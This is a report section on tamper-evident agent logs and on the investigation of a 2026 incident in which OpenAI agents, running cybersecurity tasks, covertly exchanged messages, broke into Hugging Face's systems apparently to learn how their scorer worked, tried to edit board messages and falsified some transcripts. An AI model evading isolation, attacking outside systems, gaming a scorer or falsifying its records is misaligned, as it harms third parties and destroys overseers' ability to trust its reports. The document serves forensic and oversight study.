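This makes the deletion visible but does not show that it was justified. Someone could delete an embarrassing entry and label the deletion a privacy request. The old hash covers only the erased contents, so someone could also later change the reason stated in the tombstone. Adding a new signed entry for each erasure, as *aiAuthZ* does, would protect the stated reason. The entry could name the person who approved the erasure and include a hash of the tombstone.

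The format can also keep a hash of the erased contents to prove that they once existed. But someone may be able to recover the contents by hashing guesses until one matches. If the only unknown part of an entry were a price between 16.20 and 18.00, they could hash all 181 possibilities almost instantly. Names and telephone numbers can be vulnerable in the same way, so a hash may still count as personal data. A logger can prevent such guessing by adding a long random value to the contents before hashing, and destroying that value when it erases the contents.

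Deleting the log entry may not remove the customer's details from the agent's memory, search indexes or backups. In OpenClaw, deleting a session leaves the transcript on the disk, because the program only renames the file and removes it from the index. The remaining file helps investigators but may surprise a user who thought the conversation was gone. The shop would need to find every copy. It would also need to log changes to the agent's memory, because they may affect its later decisions.

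After a proper erasure, an overseer may still be able to tell that an entry existed, where it was in the log and who approved its removal. But if the shop has erased the approval for the 16.50 price, nobody can check whether that approval covered the item or was still valid. The overseer should therefore finish any pending checks before the entry is erased and record the result without the customer's details.

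## How well did investigators reconstruct a large agent incident?

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 showed how much investigators can establish from the records an operator happens to have kept. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, some of which were unintentionally impossible. It meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into parts of its production systems between 11 and 13 July. Most of them seem to have been trying to find out how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked. According to OpenAI, most of the activity came from a research model that it never intended to release, and a smaller part came from the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

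Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July without naming a culprit. Four days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved. It then let two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examine its records. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published their report on 26 August.

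### The evidence

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts (traces that include the model's reasoning) and a copy of the agents' message board. The copy contained 1.2 million relevant entries, but most were fragments of files that agents had split up to share. After grouping the fragments, the investigators counted more than 70,000 messages and files.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators found moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example in a reply from a website, and estimated the times of the actions in between. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so errors may be larger in stretches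 with few of them. Such estimates can show which afternoon an agent joined the attack, but they could not settle a dispute about events two seconds apart, like the one over the shop's price of 16.50.

Many transcripts also had gaps. Sometimes an agent's container (its isolated computing environment) reset to an earlier state, and the agent's latest actions disappeared from its transcript, although messages it had already posted stayed on the board. One agent later noticed messages of its own that it did not remember sending. METR estimates that resets erased from the transcripts 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board. Other transcripts ended early for unknown reasons.

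### How much was missing?

The investigators used the message board to measure completeness because they needed a count from outside the transcripts. They randomly selected 100 messages, excluding files, and had AI agents search every transcript for the action that wrote each one.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action | 6 |
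| Found neither | 1 |

The middle group included messages sent after a transcript had cut off and messages from a period lost to a reset. (METR's detailed breakdown of this group adds up to seven.) The investigators concluded that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it.

Finding 93 in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true share of about 86% to 97%. The test also covers only messages on this board. OpenAI told the investigators it estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication through the same software. The investigators found this plausible but did not check it carefully. Agents also exchanged some files through outside services, and they could have done things they never posted about.

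An earlier version of this test had led OpenAI to give the investigators more transcripts. On their second visit, they had only about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Their sample of messages included 15 about the attack, and they could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 such messages and traced 25%. It then provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for contact with the board, including some the investigators already had. While working with this larger set on their third visit, the investigators discovered that agents had falsified some of the records.

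### What does finding no subtler falsification show?

METR found falsified records in over 7% of the transcripts, and all the falsification it found was small in scale. The true share is probably higher, because the AI classifier used for the count missed several cases that the investigators found in other ways.

The investigators also looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none. How reassuring this is depends on how likely their search was to find it. If there were ten subtle cases, a search with an independent 30% chance of catching each one would miss all of them only 3% of the time, but a search with a 1% chance would miss them all 90% of the time. Nobody knows the real chance, because the investigators had no known examples of subtle falsification to test their search on.

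METR gives a separate reason to doubt that serious falsification took place. The experiments it found were far from being able to hide their own traces, and if agents had got that far, some intermediate attempts should have been visible. The investigators also saw no messages announcing such a success, though they did not search for them thoroughly. The argument is good for agents that shared their progress on the board, as many did, but weaker for an agent that worked alone. It makes widespread, undetected falsification unlikely, but it does not show that any particular entry is true.

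The investigators also saw agents try to edit or delete messages on the message board, but never saw an attempt succeed. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to the system that held the board, which OpenAI copied the next day. The investigators had no transcripts from 19 July, so they could not check whether agents had changed the board before OpenAI copied it.

Tracing messages on the board back to transcripts helps show that they are genuine, but it cannot reveal deleted messages. To find those, an investigator would have to start from the transcripts and check that every message an agent posted was still on the board. The investigators compiled about 110,000 messages from the transcripts, but for a different purpose. They believe this total exceeds the board's 70,000 mainly because it includes duplicates and failed attempts to post, so the difference is not evidence of deletion.

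### AI analysts and their errors

Semafor, a news outlet, compared the length of the transcripts to 10,000 novels. One person reading a novel a day would need 27 years to finish them. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which used about $400,000 worth of computing credits and wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked samples by hand but often had to accept the agents' conclusions. They caught several errors:

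- One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time.
- Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
- An early search for deception did not pick up the falsified records.
- A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten results, of which only three to six were real.
- One analysis described an agent that had used stolen credentials to submit a misleadingly labelled code change to Hugging Face, but did not make clear that this was malicious. When the investigators asked a second AI analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern.

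The investigators believe that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. Nobody knows how many other errors remain. The error rates of AI auditors on labelled test sets are little help in estimating that number, because these transcripts had no labels to check the analysts' answers against.

The choice of model also created a conflict of interest. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigators were asking a model to assess copies of itself. METR found that the AI analysts often uncritically adopted the agents' point of view. The investigators did not catch an analyst lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly criticized the investigation for relying so heavily on AI.

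Hugging Face avoided this conflict by luck, since it did not know at the time which model had attacked it. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack data. It then used GLM-5.2, a model from another developer that it could run on its own computers.

### OpenAI's control and the critics

OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators. This excluded several related matters:

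- the unsanctioned message boards that agents had used during training since May
- the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems
- how the behaviour arose in training
- whether it was part of a wider pattern

The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased others. They state that, apart from the removals they disclose in the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted the computing credits. It acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of its drafting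 and editing decisions, but it stands by its findings.

Critics argued that the team was too small and its remit too narrow. Some said nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and refuse access after the next incident. Others objected to using GPT-5.6 Sol as an analyst, because the method would fail completely if the model were covering for other agents.

The investigators anticipated one of these points, writing that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. Given the volume of text, this is hard to dispute, and it justifies using AI. But it does not justify using a model that had taken part, or explain why six days should have been enough. A model from another developer could have rechecked a sample of the analysis, though METR's report does not make clear whether OpenAI would have allowed this.

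OpenAI responded to some of the investigators' criticism. It invited them back twice and supplied the larger set of transcripts after they showed that the first set was incomplete.

### Which conclusions had independent support?

The strongest evidence came from separate investigations by two companies, which produced matching findings. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the outside account that OpenAI's agents had used for storage. Credentials are long and practically impossible to guess, so the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

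Hugging Face also had a record of the agents' actions that did not come from OpenAI. According to the company's summary, reproduced in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, it recovered about 17,600 actions from logs that the agents had left on a third party's server, and compared those logs with its own platform logs. The comparison matters because the agents controlled that server and could have altered anything on it. Harmless material was also a problem, because the recovered events were full of agents' monologues and test code that resembled malicious software, according to SANS, a security training organisation.

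A third company, the cloud computing provider Modal, confirmed one step in the attack. Its chief technology officer told Reuters that the attack had used a server a Modal customer had left open (quoted in Willison, 2026).

| Conclusion | Main evidence | Whose word it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's platform logs | Hugging Face, later confirmed by OpenAI |
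| OpenAI's agents were responsible | Matching credentials, server name and storage account | Both companies |
| The intruder opened only five customer datasets | Hugging Face's investigation | Mainly Hugging Face |
| About 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack | Transcripts and the copy of the board | OpenAI for the data, METR for the analysis |
| Most agents wanted to learn about the scorer | Reasoning in the transcripts, classified by AI | OpenAI for the data, METR for the analysis |
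| The transcripts were unredacted | METR saw no sign of redaction | OpenAI |
| Nothing critical is missing from 26 June to 6 July | One transcript | OpenAI |
| The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data | OpenAI's investigation, with advisers it hired | OpenAI |

Hugging Face's evidence showed what the agents did much better than why they did it. The company inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test. The investigators, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that learning about the scorer was a more important motive. An AI analyst classified 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other runs. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records of other runs for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these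 labels closely, and an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what caused its behaviour.

Readers also cannot judge for themselves how far OpenAI's instructions contributed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report left out the exact prompt and that Hugging Face published more of its underlying evidence. METR describes the instructions only in general terms. OpenAI told agents to use one specific vulnerability and said that other approaches would fail.

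### Which records would have settled the doubts?

Most of the remaining doubts concern records that OpenAI could have kept with existing methods.

| Doubt | Record that would have helped |
|---|---|
| Did anyone change the board before OpenAI copied it? | Hashes of the board, sent to an outside witness every few minutes |
| Did the recorded actions really happen? | A second log that the agents could not reach, or receipts from the systems they used |
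| What happened in the missing periods? | Numbered entries, copied out of each container as the agent worked |
| Which of two nearly simultaneous actions came first? | A time and sequence number for every action |
| Did OpenAI hand over every relevant transcript? | A list of all runs, with a hash of each transcript, lodged with an outsider as the runs ended |

The witness and the second log would have had to be in place before the agents gained control of the systems that held the records.

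The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of the software that agents had been using to communicate, so they could not study how the earlier coordination developed. A later investigation might be able to recover the older messages, because OpenAI says it preserved the storage of the system it took offline on 5 July. OpenAI also encrypted the research model instead of deleting it. With controlled access, outside researchers could give the model similar tasks and test whether the motives in the transcripts explain what it does.
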